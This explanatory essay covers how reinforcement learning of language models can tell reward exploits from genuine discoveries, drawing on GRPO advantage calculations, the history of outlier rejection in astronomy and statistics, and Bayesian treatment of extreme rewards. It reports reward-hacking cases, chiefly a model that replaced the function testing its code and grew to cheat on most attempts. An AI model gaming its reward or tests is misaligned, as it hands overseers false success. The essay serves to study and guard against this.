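# When Reinforcement Learning Should Treat a Surprising High Reward as an Error and When as a Discovery

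## Surprising success in reinforcement learning and what a filter does with it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Classic textbooks teach the method using backgammon, Atari games and small simulated worlds. AI developers now also apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at tasks such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software.

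A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, together with its reward. Occasionally a rollout scores far above any before it. The attempt may have exploited a flaw in the scoring rule, or it may have found a good method that nobody had thought of. Some training systems use a filter, a rule that changes how a successful rollout affects training when the rollout looks suspicious. A filter that keeps the system from learning to exploit flaws can also keep it from learning good new methods.

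### From scored rollouts to a changed model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so sixteen attempts at the same problem usually produce sixteen different texts. Each attempt is called a rollout, and its advantage is how much higher its reward is than the rewards of the other attempts. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a rollout's tokens a little more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger advantage causes a larger adjustment.

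This procedure gives the model no information about why an attempt scored well. In the common setup, training reinforces the whole text equally, including any steps that contributed nothing. The model can also learn only from what it writes, so even a brilliant method has no effect on training if it never appears in a rollout. If it appears once in a thousand attempts, it affects training only that once.

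### Why the reward differs from the intended goal

The reward is a number that some procedure can compute, and it is never quite the same as the intended goal, which is what the designers want done. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives typical examples of rewards that a program calculates: a unit test, which runs the model's code and compares the output with the correct one, or an exact match between the model's answer and a stored answer. Other training systems use a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer.

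All of these procedures discard information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the scorer as a compression of the goal that gives many different behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward if the scorer checks only the last line. This does little harm early in training, when outputs that earn high reward are mostly good. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, where the scorer is least reliable.

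Better scoring narrows the gap, but a mathematical result gives reason to doubt that it can close it. Skalse and colleagues, as summarised in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), call a stand-in reward hackable if some change of behaviour raises it while lowering the true objective. They proved that a stand-in that differs from the true objective is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two is constant. The theorem establishes that such changes exist, but how often training finds them is an empirical question.

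### Exploits and discoveries

An exploit, or reward hack, is a rollout that earns high reward through a flaw in the scoring without achieving the intended goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A discovery is a rollout that earns high reward by achieving the intended goal in a way the designers did not expect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal.

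An error and a discovery can produce identical entries in a reward log. Suppose a model is learning to speed up a slow program. The scoring rule runs the new version on ten stored inputs, confirms that the outputs are right, and gives a reward equal to the speedup. The best rollout so far has earned 1.4. Then a rollout earns 30 because its program recognises the ten stored inputs and prints memorised answers, though it would fail on any other input. In a second training run, a rollout earns 30 because its program uses an algebraic identity to avoid most of the calculation, and it gives the right answer on every input. The log records both rollouts as "task 212, outputs correct, reward 30.0".

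Each of these is a surprising success until somebody looks further. Krakovna and colleagues place exploits and desirable novel solutions on one spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." That seems right if it means we lack a general test, but single cases are often easier to judge. Looking at the table settles the Lego case, and trying an eleventh input settles the invented one. The harder cases fall between exploits and desirable solutions. In the *Steering RL Training* experiments, a small language model could cheat on programming problems by replacing the function that tested its code. Some rollouts replaced the function and also solved the problem correctly. Whether such a rollout is legitimate depends on what the designers would say about it, and they may never have considered the question.

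### Two meanings of surprise

A success can be surprising because its reward is extreme or because its method is improbable, meaning the current model would very rarely write such a text. Successes are often surprising in only one of these ways.

The cheating rollouts in *Steering RL Training* used a rare method but earned only the ordinary reward for a correct solution. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of attempts. Conversely, a conventional program can earn an extreme reward if a hardware glitch during timing makes it record an enormous speedup.

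A filter may react to a surprising reward or to a surprising method. A reward filter needs only a record of past scores, but it misses any exploit that earns a normal reward. A method filter can catch such an exploit, but it needs a sensible measure of improbability. Any long text has a tiny probability, because that probability is the product of hundreds or thousands of token probabilities, so the filter must compare the rollout with others of similar length or check how often the same approach has appeared before. A method filter also has the greatest effect on unfamiliar strategies, which are where discoveries come from.

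### Four outcomes and five responses

The monitor is the part of a filter that flags rollouts. It may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model. A surprising success is either an exploit or a discovery, and the filter either keeps or removes it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Filter keeps it | Filter removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | A miss: training makes the exploit more likely | The filter has done its job |
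| Discovery | Training makes the new method more likely | A false alarm: the model does not learn the new method |

False alarms also include ordinary legitimate rollouts that the monitor flags. A miss is easier to notice than a discovery the filter removed. Misses tend to grow because each reward for cheating makes the model cheat more often. In *Steering RL Training*, cheating went from 0.09% of attempts to outnumbering correct solutions within about 80 to 100 training steps when nothing intervened. An engineer who read the rollouts at that stage would be unlikely to overlook it. When the filter removes a discovery, the training run looks normal, but the model is less good than it might have been.

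Removal is also only one of the things a filter can do. There are five possible responses to a surprising success:

- Keep it, and let it count in full.
- Clip it: cap the reward or its influence, so that an extreme success counts as a moderate one.
- Screen it: leave it out of the training update.
- Penalise it: give it a low reward, so that training moves the model away from it.
- Hold it for a check, meaning a further test by means that do not share the flaws of the original scoring, such as fresh inputs or a second machine.

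Only the last response adds information about whether the rollout is an exploit or a discovery. The other four rely on the monitor's output alone. However, checks take time and money, and some goals have no second test.

### Sixteen rollouts, one success

What each response does to the model depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages. A widely used algorithm for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method it replaced trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO does without that network. It draws a group of rollouts for the same question and takes the group's own average as the standard of comparison:

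advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a reward from the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. The usual objective also contains a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version.

*Steering RL Training* used groups of 16 rollouts. If one rollout in such a group scores 1 and the other fifteen score 0, the mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √15/16, about 0.242. The success is 15/16 above the mean, so its advantage is (15/16) ÷ (√15/16) = √15, about +3.87. Each failure has an advantage of −1/√15, about −0.26.

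*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when k rollouts out of N succeed, each success has advantage √((N − k)/k). A lone success out of sixteen therefore has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, almost four times the advantage of 1 that each success has when eight of the sixteen succeed. GRPO thus amplifies rare successes before any filter is applied, whether they are exploits or discoveries. The table shows what the five responses do to the group with one success, with two versions each of clipping and of the penalty.

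| Response | Advantage of the lone success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Clip its reward to 0.5 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Clip its advantage to 1.5 | +1.50 | −0.26 |
| Screen | no part in the update | 0 |
| Penalise: reward becomes 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalise: reward becomes −1 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| Hold for a check | undecided | undecided |

Screening the lone success silences the whole group. Fifteen zeros remain, every one of them equal to the mean, and there is nothing to learn from. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general fact: with rewards of 0 and 1 the group's variance is the mean times one minus the mean, which is zero exactly when all the rewards are identical. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is zero instead of an error.)

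If the screened rollout was a discovery, its method may not appear again for a long time. A method that appears in 0.09% of attempts, as the cheating did at first, appears in about 1.4% of groups of sixteen, or one group in seventy. If a filter screens it every time, it stays that rare unless training on other rollouts happens to make it more common.

A reward of −1 flips the advantage from +3.87 to −3.87, so training moves the model away from the method as strongly as it would have moved towards it. The fifteen failures each get a small push upwards because they are now better than average. If the method is an exploit, this is mostly what the designers want, although reinforcing the failures is undesirable. If it is a discovery, this is the worst possible result, because the update discourages only the attempt that achieved the intended goal.

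A milder penalty sets the rollout's reward to 0, the same as the failures. In this group, that has the same effect as screening, but the two differ when other rollouts have also succeeded. Suppose four of the sixteen succeed and the monitor flags one of the four. Without the filter, the flagged rollout would have an advantage of +1.73. Screening removes it and leaves the other three successes at +2.00, so the group still provides a learning signal. Setting its reward to 0 gives it an advantage of −0.48, and setting it to −1 gives it −2.32. The choice between screening and a penalty therefore matters in easy groups as well as hard ones, but a single flag can remove the entire learning signal only in hard groups. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did, but harmed programming ability more when the monitor was inaccurate.

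If the trainer holds the rollout for a check, it must hold the whole group too, because the failures' advantages depend on the verdict. Each failure's advantage is −0.26 if the success counts and +0.26 if the success gets a penalty of −1.

### How the normalisation hides an extreme reward

In the second row of the table, halving the reward of the lone success changed nothing because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which here grows in proportion to that distance. Suppose fifteen rollouts score a and one scores a + d, where d is any positive number. The mean is a + d/16, so the lone success lies 15d/16 above it. The standard deviation is d√15/16. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation cancels d and leaves √15. The advantage is therefore about 3.87 whether the lone success beats the other rollouts by 1, 30 or a million.

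The figure is also an upper limit, because no rollout in a group of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, whatever the rewards are. For the groups of 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the limit is 7.94. Some programs compute the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n, which lowers the limit to (n − 1)/√n, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) notes. For sixteen rollouts, that limit is 3.75.

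When the failures are unequal, the cancellation is approximate but close. Suppose the reward is a speedup and, of sixteen rollouts, eight score 1.0 and seven score 1.2. The last rollout's advantage is 3.54 if it scores 2, and 3.87 if it scores either 18 or 64. The two larger scores come from *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports an 18-fold speedup of graphics-processor code that was an artefact of the timing and a 64-fold speedup that was genuine. GRPO would push the model about equally hard towards either.

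This gives some protection against absurdly large false rewards, which do no more damage than modest ones, but none against small errors. If fifteen rollouts score exactly 1.00 and the sixteenth scores 1.01 because of a rounding quirk, the sixteenth gets +3.87 as well. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes the same effect for small bonus rewards, which the division can stretch into full-sized advantages. A filter that looks for extreme successes has to read the raw rewards, because the advantages no longer show how extreme a reward was.

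Some trainers subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division biases training by weighting questions differently according to their difficulty, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. In the speedup group above, a final score of 2 then has an advantage of 0.85, a score of 18 has 15.85 and a score of 64 has 58.97. Without the division, the size of a surprising reward counts in full, so capping the raw reward directly reduces its effect on the model.

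## The scientific dispute over rejecting outliers, from Bessel to Anscombe

Astronomers and surveyors faced a simpler version of this choice from the eighteenth century onwards. They measured one quantity several times and averaged the readings, but sometimes one reading lay far from the rest. It might be a blunder that would distort the average, but if they dropped it, their own judgment would partly determine the result.

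Harter (1974), in *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives*, describes an early case in which rejecting outliers changed the result considerably. In 1755 Roger Boscovich tried to estimate how flattened the Earth is from five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude. Each of the ten possible pairs of measurements gave a value for the flattening. Averaging all ten led to 1/255. Leaving out the two most discrepant pairs, one of which implied an Earth stretched towards the poles, led to 1/195. Boscovich published both figures but was not satisfied with either.

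### Bessel's rule and its cost

In 1778 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to the astronomers' habit of throwing out readings that seemed too far from the truth while giving all the others equal weight. He would reject a reading only if some accident during the observation had made it doubtful. Adrien-Marie Legendre took the other side in 1805, when he published the method of least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. If an equation left an error that seemed too large to accept, Legendre recommended dropping that equation and calculating again from the rest.

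The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel sided with Bernoulli in 1838. He wrote that he had never rejected an observation merely because of its large residual, the gap between the reading and the fitted value. He gave every completed observation equal weight because "only through strict observance of this rule could we remove arbitrariness" from the results. The statistician Anscombe quotes the remark in *Rejection of Outliers* (1960) as one of the first on the subject.

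Bessel's argument is mainly about the observer, who can move the result towards what he expected, perhaps without noticing, if he is free to drop any reading that looks wrong. Keeping every reading prevents this but doesn't protect against blunders, and a single bad enough reading can ruin an average of any number of good ones. Anscombe noticed that even writers who condemned rejection altogether tended to make an exception for obviously incorrect readings. To apply that exception, they too had to decide how wrong a reading must look to count as obviously incorrect.

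### Probability rules and their critics

In 1852 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce proposed a rule for rejecting outliers that would give every user the same answer. According to MathWorld, it compares how likely the full set of residuals is with how likely it becomes if certain readings are treated as abnormal. It can consider several suspect readings together, so one extreme reading is less likely to hide another. In 1863 William Chauvenet offered a simpler rule, which rejects a reading if an equally large set of good readings would contain, on average, fewer than half a reading that far from the mean.

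With ten readings, half a reading corresponds to a chance of 1 in 20 for each. A normally distributed reading has a 5% chance of lying more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule rejects anything beyond that distance. If all ten readings are good, the rule keeps each one with probability 0.95 and keeps all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. About 40% of good samples therefore lose at least one reading, and the share stays close to that in larger samples.

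This assumes the astronomer knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the astronomer must estimate both from the ten readings, the share falls to a little over a quarter, because an extreme reading inflates the standard deviation used to judge it.

The two rules provoked what Anscombe calls a heated discussion. The bibliography *Miscellaneous Investigations 1851-1865* records that George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, opposed Peirce's criterion in a published letter of 1856, and that Joseph Winlock answered his objections in detail. According to its sequel, *Miscellaneous Investigations 1866-1875*, the astronomer E. J. Stone rejected both rules in 1868 and proposed his own. From 1873 J. W. L. Glaisher exchanged papers with Stone on the question. Anscombe described Peirce, Chauvenet, Glaisher and others as wallowing "in the probability quagmire", and doubted that the statisticians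 of his own day thought much more clearly.

Cockayne (1962), in *Treatment of Outlying Observations*, explains Stone's reasoning. Stone supposed that a given observer makes one gross error in every m readings, and m became known as the "modulus of carelessness". His rule sets the cutoff so that a good reading has a 1 in m chance of exceeding it, which he thought would reject readings at exactly the right rate.

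However, a rule can reject the right number of readings and still discard good ones. Suppose m is 100, which puts the cutoff at 2.58 standard deviations, and an observer takes 1,000 readings, ten of which are blunders. Even if the rule catches all ten, it also rejects about ten of the 990 good readings, so about half of the readings it rejects are good.

In 1884 the American engineer Wright, in *A Treatise on the Adjustment of Observations*, suggested a rule for computers, as people who did calculations were then called, to use when they had not made the observations themselves. By Anscombe's account, Wright would reject any reading whose residual exceeded five times the probable error. The probable error is the deviation that half of all errors exceed, so the cutoff is 3.37 standard deviations. Wright defended the rule by its effect on good readings. It would reject only about one in a thousand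 of them, "and therefore little damage will be done in any case."

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys described a further difficulty with any sharp cutoff in *An Alternative to the Rejection of Observations* (1932). Suppose the limit is four standard deviations from the mean and one of n readings lies 4.5 away. Rejecting it moves the mean by about 4.5/n standard deviations and shrinks the calculated spread, so a second reading that was inside the limit may now lie outside it. A training filter that compares new rewards only with those it has accepted can fail similarly. If it rejects a genuine improvement, the range of accepted rewards stays narrow, and the next improvement looks just as extreme.

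### Outliers and spurious readings

Anscombe complained that his predecessors all treated rejection as something like a significance test, asking how improbable a reading would be if nothing had gone wrong. Cockayne gives a much-used example of fifteen measurements of the apparent radius of Venus, with two outlying residuals, −1.40 and +1.01. Frank Grubbs applied a test he published in 1950, rejecting −1.40 at the 5% level and retaining +1.01. The result shows that a residual of −1.40 would be rare among good readings, but not whether anybody made a mistake or whether dropping that reading improves the estimate.

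Anscombe defines an outlier as a reading with an unusually large residual, which anyone can see in the data. A spurious reading is one that contains an abnormally large error, and whether a reading is spurious is usually a matter of conjecture. He distinguishes three sources of variation in a survey of the heights of people who work at one place. The first is people's actual differences in height, which are part of what the survey studies. The second is measurement error, such as misreading the tape or making an arithmetical slip. The third is what he calls execution error, such as including someone who does not work there or measuring something other than height.

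When a company measures its employees' heights, an exceptionally tall employee produces an outlier that is not spurious. If a short employee stands on a box, the reading is spurious but may not be an outlier. Surprising successes in training fall into similar categories. A discovery is part of the real variation among rollouts, and a glitch in a timer is a measurement error. A program that replaces its own test resembles an execution error, because the scorer then measures something other than the intended goal.

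Anscombe also held that an observer who suspects a reading should check or repeat it if possible, and consider rejecting it only if that is impossible. Wright's treatise gives surveyors similar advice. If an ordinary chain and a carefully tested standard give widely different values for the same distance, the surveyor should suspect the chain and examine it before going on. Wright adds that repetition by one observer using one method never settles a value, because every repetition contains the same personal error. In longitude work, two observers changed places halfway through to cancel this error. Rerunning a flawed scorer has the same weakness as repeating a measurement with one observer and one method.

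### Premium, protection and the danger of fire

Anscombe compared a rule for rejecting outliers to a householder's fire insurance, because a chemist who does routine analyses already knows that readings sometimes go wrong and needs to limit the damage. He asked what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how much danger of fire there really is. A householder who knows that fires happen does not worry much about the last question if the premium is moderate and the protection is good.

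Anscombe measured premium and protection by the variance of the final estimate, which equals its average squared error when the estimate has no bias. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, write his definitions as formulas, in which μ is the true mean, ȳ is the plain average, μ̂ is the estimate after applying the rule, Var is the variance and E is the average over many samples.

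premium = [Var(μ̂) − Var(ȳ)] / Var(ȳ), when every reading is good

protection = [E(ȳ − μ)² − E(μ̂ − μ)²] / E(ȳ − μ)², when one reading is spurious

Neither formula contains the rejection rate, which earlier authors had focused on. Anscombe remarked that most modern rules rejected about one in every 20n good readings, where n is the sample size, and that nobody seemed to have asked why.

For a large sample with a known standard deviation, a 2% premium sets the cutoff at 3.14 standard deviations, which rejects 0.17% of good readings. The premium is more than ten times the rejection rate because the rule removes only readings far from the mean, which have the most influence on the average. Each good reading it rejects adds to the premium in proportion to its squared distance from the mean. For the rejected readings, that squared distance averages about 11.7 times the variance, and 0.17% of 11.7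 is 2%.

The protection depends on the size of the spurious reading's bias. If the bias equals the cutoff, 3.14 standard deviations, the rule catches the reading only about half the time. Once the bias reaches about 5.1 standard deviations, the rule works well and misses the reading in about 2% of cases. Between those values, the rule helps but still leaves a good deal of error.

A 1% premium sets the cutoff at 3.37, the same value Wright had chosen as a rule of thumb, and the rule then works well for biases of about 5.4 or more. By the same approximate formula, Chauvenet's rule for ten readings of known spread has a premium of about 26%, roughly the same as for discarding two of the ten at random. Anscombe's analysis also supports Wright's view that, for simple samples of reasonable size, the cutoff should hardly depend on the number of readings.

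### Three readings and sixteen rollouts

The calculation works much less well if the standard deviation is unknown. Suppose there are three readings and no other information about their spread. A 2% premium then requires a cutoff of 1.154638 estimated standard deviations, but none of the three readings can be more than 2/√3, or 1.154701, estimated standard deviations from their mean. The rule therefore rejects an extreme reading only when the other two almost coincide, so that its distance from the middle reading is more than 82 times the distance between the other two.

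Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd". It tests each reading against a spread that a bad reading itself inflates, so a reading with a bias of 79 true standard deviations would escape rejection about half the time. He conjectured that such rules would have little power whenever the estimate of the spread had fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom (for a simple sample, the number of readings minus one).

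A group of sixteen rollouts has 15, and GRPO also scales each reward by the group's own standard deviation. The table shows the effect of applying the historical cutoffs directly to the advantages when rewards are 0 or 1.

| Rule | Cutoff | One success in 16 (advantage 3.87) | Two successes (2.65 each) | Three successes (2.08 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvenet, for 16 readings | 2.15 | rejects it | rejects both | keeps all |
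| Anscombe, 2% premium | 3.14 | rejects it | keeps both | keeps all |
| Wright | 3.37 | rejects it | keeps both | keeps all |

All three rules would remove all lone successes, which come from the tasks that are hardest for the model. But in groups of twelve or fewer, no advantage can exceed 3.37, so Wright's rule would never remove anything. Neither result depends on whether the success is an exploit.

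Anscombe's calculations allow for a separate estimate of the spread from other data. A trainer can use the raw rewards of earlier rollouts for this, but they become a poor comparison as the model improves.

### Anscombe's assumptions in reinforcement learning

Anscombe listed the conditions his calculations assumed and warned that they might not hold in practice. The first is that the cause of one spurious reading does not affect neighbouring readings, as when a chemist misreads a scale once without becoming more likely to misread the next. Reinforcement learning violates this condition because rewarding one exploit makes the next more likely, as the spread of cheating in *Steering RL Training* showed.

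A missed error therefore does more harm in training than the protection formula allows for, since the formula counts only the effect of one bad reading on one average. A filter that misses 2% of errors may suit a chemist, but in training, an exploit that appears fifty times has a 64% chance of getting past it at least once, and each escape makes further appearances more likely. Once most rollouts cheat, cheating is no longer an outlier. If fifteen of sixteen rollouts cheat and score 1 while an honest attempt scores 0, the honest attempt lies 3.87 standard deviations from the mean. The premium also grows in training, because a filter that removes a discovery also loses the later rollouts that would have built on it.

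Anscombe also assumed that whether a reading is spurious is unrelated to what a sound observation would have given, and training violates this too. On an easy task, honest attempts succeed, and an exploit with the same reward gains nothing over them. On a hard task, honest attempts score 0 and the exploit gets the full +3.87, so training reinforces exploits most where honest work would have earned least. Training also makes scoring faults that give too much reward more common, because it reinforces whatever triggered them, while it discourages whatever triggers faults that give too little. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of a high reward than an ordinary theory of measurement error would suggest, though a discovery would also be most valuable on hard tasks.

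The rule must also be impartial, meaning that it uses no prior knowledge of the answer. Anscombe shows the difficulty with an invented experiment in which one yield is 13.9 and the other eight lie between 4.9 and 6.4. After he fits the effects of rows, columns and treatments, three readings have the same large residual, and dropping any one of them makes the rest fit well, so the residuals give no basis for choosing which to drop. An experimenter would guess that somebody had written 13.9 for 3.9, because dropping either of the other two implies a negative yield.

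Designers of a training system also have knowledge of this kind. For instance, they may know a processor's maximum speed and can dismiss any timing that implies a higher one. Such a limit is much stronger evidence than a general feeling that a method is implausible, because discoveries also look implausible at first.

The last assumption matters most for discoveries. Anscombe was concerned only with estimating means and similar quantities from readings whose ordinary variation is close to normal. Suppose 999 programs each run 1.4 times as fast as the original and one runs 30 times as fast. Dropping the exceptional program lowers the average speedup from 1.43 to 1.40, a small change for someone estimating typical performance. Someone who wants the fastest program would lose nearly the whole gain, and a premium expressed as a percentage of variance does not include that loss.

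Even the 0.17% rejection rate holds only if errors are normally distributed. Following Jeffreys, Anscombe mentions one alternative, Student's distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal. Under that distribution, the 3.14 cutoff would reject about 0.75% of good readings, more than four times as many.

Some statisticians looked for gentler treatments than rejection. Jeffreys suggested weights that depend on the residuals. Guttman and Smith studied Winsorization, which replaces a suspect reading with the nearest one retained, and a variant that moves it only as far as the cutoff. In *Robust Statistics* (1989), the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee recommended methods that keep outliers but give them less weight. Clipping is the counterpart of these methods in training. However, statisticians designed them to estimate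 a typical value, and a good estimate of the typical rollout does not identify the best one.

Anscombe's reasoning applies to one step in training, where the mean reward of a group of rollouts is estimated so that each rollout can be compared with it. A false reward of 30 raises that mean and makes every correctly scored rollout in the group look worse, so a trainer has good reason to leave it out of the calculation. The trainer can decide separately whether the model should learn from the rollout that received the false reward.

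Anscombe drew a similar distinction in his advice on reporting. If an outlier certainly came from a gross error that nobody could correct, the analyst could discard and forget it, because the act of observation had failed. If it came from real variability in the population, the analyst might still leave it out of a least-squares calculation but should report it alongside the result. A training system can follow this advice by storing each flagged rollout with its raw reward and the reason for the flag, so that someone can examine it later.

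## Theory: how far an extreme reward should be believed

Anscombe's insurance view lets a chemist choose a cutoff without knowing exactly how often readings are wrong. But a trainer who wants to judge whether a particular surprising success is genuine needs to know both how often rewards are wrong and how often genuine successes of that size occur.

### Base rates

Suppose that discoveries occur once in 10,000 rollouts and exploits once in 1,000, and that both earn the same very high reward. A million rollouts then contain 100 discoveries and 1,000 exploits, so only 1 in 11 surprising successes is a discovery, even though the scorer grades 99.9% of all rollouts correctly.

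If a check passes 99% of discoveries and only 2% of exploits, then 99 discoveries and 20 exploits from the million rollouts pass it. A surprising success that passes is therefore a discovery with probability 99/119, or 83%. One that fails is almost certainly an exploit, because the failures consist of 980 exploits and one discovery. Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds form, since the check multiplies the odds of a discovery by 99/2, or 49.5, raising them from 1:10 to 4.95:1.

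The result depends on the base rates as much as on the check. If training makes exploits ten times as common, a success that passes the same check has only a 33% chance of being a discovery. The rates in this example are invented, and a real trainer would struggle to measure the rate of discoveries because a run may contain only a handful of them.

The calculation also treats all surprising successes alike, but whether a reward of 30 is more or less credible than a reward of 3 depends on how errors and true values are distributed.

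### Normal errors and the optimizer's curse

Write the reward as true value plus error. Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that errors are independent of them and also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Among rollouts with reward u, the average true value is then

expected true value = u / (1 + s²)

If s is 1, the trainer should estimate the true value as half the reward. A reward of 4 could consist of a true value of 4 and an error of 0, or a true value of 0 and an error of 4, but a true value of 2 and an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as either, because normal probabilities fall steeply away from the mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The expected true value still rises with the reward, so a rollout with a higher reward is always the better choice.

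The discount matters most when someone picks the highest of many scores. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate by that amount. With thirty options the shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For the best of sixteen rollouts it is 1.77, and for the best of ten thousand it is 3.85.

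The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%. Ordinary noise is therefore less of a problem in a training run whose methods differ enormously in quality than in one whose methods are about equally good.

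Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior distribution, which describes the true values that were plausible beforehand, and ranking the options by the result. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the naive estimate of the outcome too optimistic but does not mean the optimizer is choosing badly. That holds if all the estimates are equally reliable, because shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged, but it can fail if they aren't. With the same standard normal prior, a reward of 4 whose error has standard deviation 1 shrinks to 2, while a reward of 3 whose error has standard deviation 0.5 shrinks only to 2.4, so the option with the lower observed reward is the better choice.

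### Errors that are usually zero

Timer glitches and exploits leave most rewards correct and make a few badly wrong, unlike a small normal error added to every score. We can model this by keeping the true values standard normal but making the error exactly zero 99% of the time and otherwise normal with standard deviation 10. The variance of the error is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as for the normal error with s = 1, so the two scorers have the same average squared error and the same correlation with true value.

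For a given reward, the trainer has to compare two explanations. A correctly scored rollout has a reward near 2 about 137 times as often as a glitch produces one, so the trainer can believe a reward of 2 almost entirely. Near 4, glitches are 2.8 times as common as correct scores. Near 6, they are about 55,000 times as common. If w is the probability that the score is correct, the expected true value is

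w × u + (1 − w) × u/101

where the second term is the shrinkage formula with s = 10.

The second column of the table gives the expected true value with normal errors, and the third gives it with occasional glitches. The last column includes both glitches and discoveries, with one true value in a thousand drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10.

| Reward | Normal error | Rare large errors | Rare large errors and rare discoveries |
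|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 15.00 | 0.30 | 2.95 |

When large errors are rare, the expected true reward rises with the observed reward, peaks at about 2.78 when the observed reward is near 3.1, and then falls sharply. A rollout that scores 6 has a lower expected true reward than one that scores 1. Clipping would work badly here, because capping rewards at 3 would make the rollout that scored 6 look like one of the best in the run.

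The last column shows that the collapse is not a general rule. Discoveries are one in a thousand there and glitches one in a hundred, so a reward of 30 is genuine only about 9% of the time, close to the 1/11 in the base-rate example. But 9% of 30 is still large enough to make its expected true value, 2.95, the highest in the column. A surprising success can therefore be the most promising rollout of the run even when it is probably false.

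### Conflicts between a reward and a prior

Statisticians have studied this kind of collapse for decades. In 1973, Philip Dawid set out conditions under which a Bayesian calculation increasingly ignores an outlier as the outlier moves away from the other evidence. In 1979, Anthony O'Hagan gave alternative conditions that are easier to verify. Both worked on location models, in which the unknown quantity is the centre of a distribution. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) continues this research for models that fit a line to data.

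O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed fifty years of this work. When a prior and an observation disagree sharply, a model built on normal distributions produces a compromise between them, which may be a value that neither supports. The shrinkage formula does this when it turns a reward of 30 into an estimate of 15. As the conflict grows, a heavy-tailed model usually gives more weight to one source and partly or wholly discounts the other.

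Whether an extreme reward is better explained by a high true value or by an error depends on which has the heavier tail. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean. If true values are standard normal and errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a reward of 30 implies an expected true value of about 0.07, so an observer would treat it as a fault in the scorer. If the two distributions are swapped, the same reward implies an expected true value of about 29.93, and the observer would treat it as a discovery.

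The two observers can't tell from the reward alone which model is right. They need other evidence about how often each kind of extreme occurs. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the existing proofs "do not begin to address" models as complex as those routinely used in practice.

### Two theorems about very high rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about a selector that accepts only rollouts with reward above a threshold t, as t increases. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The reward is V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and both theorems assume that V and X are independent.

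Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires three further conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that for very high thresholds the sum of two independent errors exceeds the threshold twice as often as a single error does.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

The expected true value of the accepted rollouts then tends to the ordinary mean of V, so selecting for an extremely high reward approaches being no better than selecting at random.

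Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then the expected true value of the accepted rollouts grows without limit.

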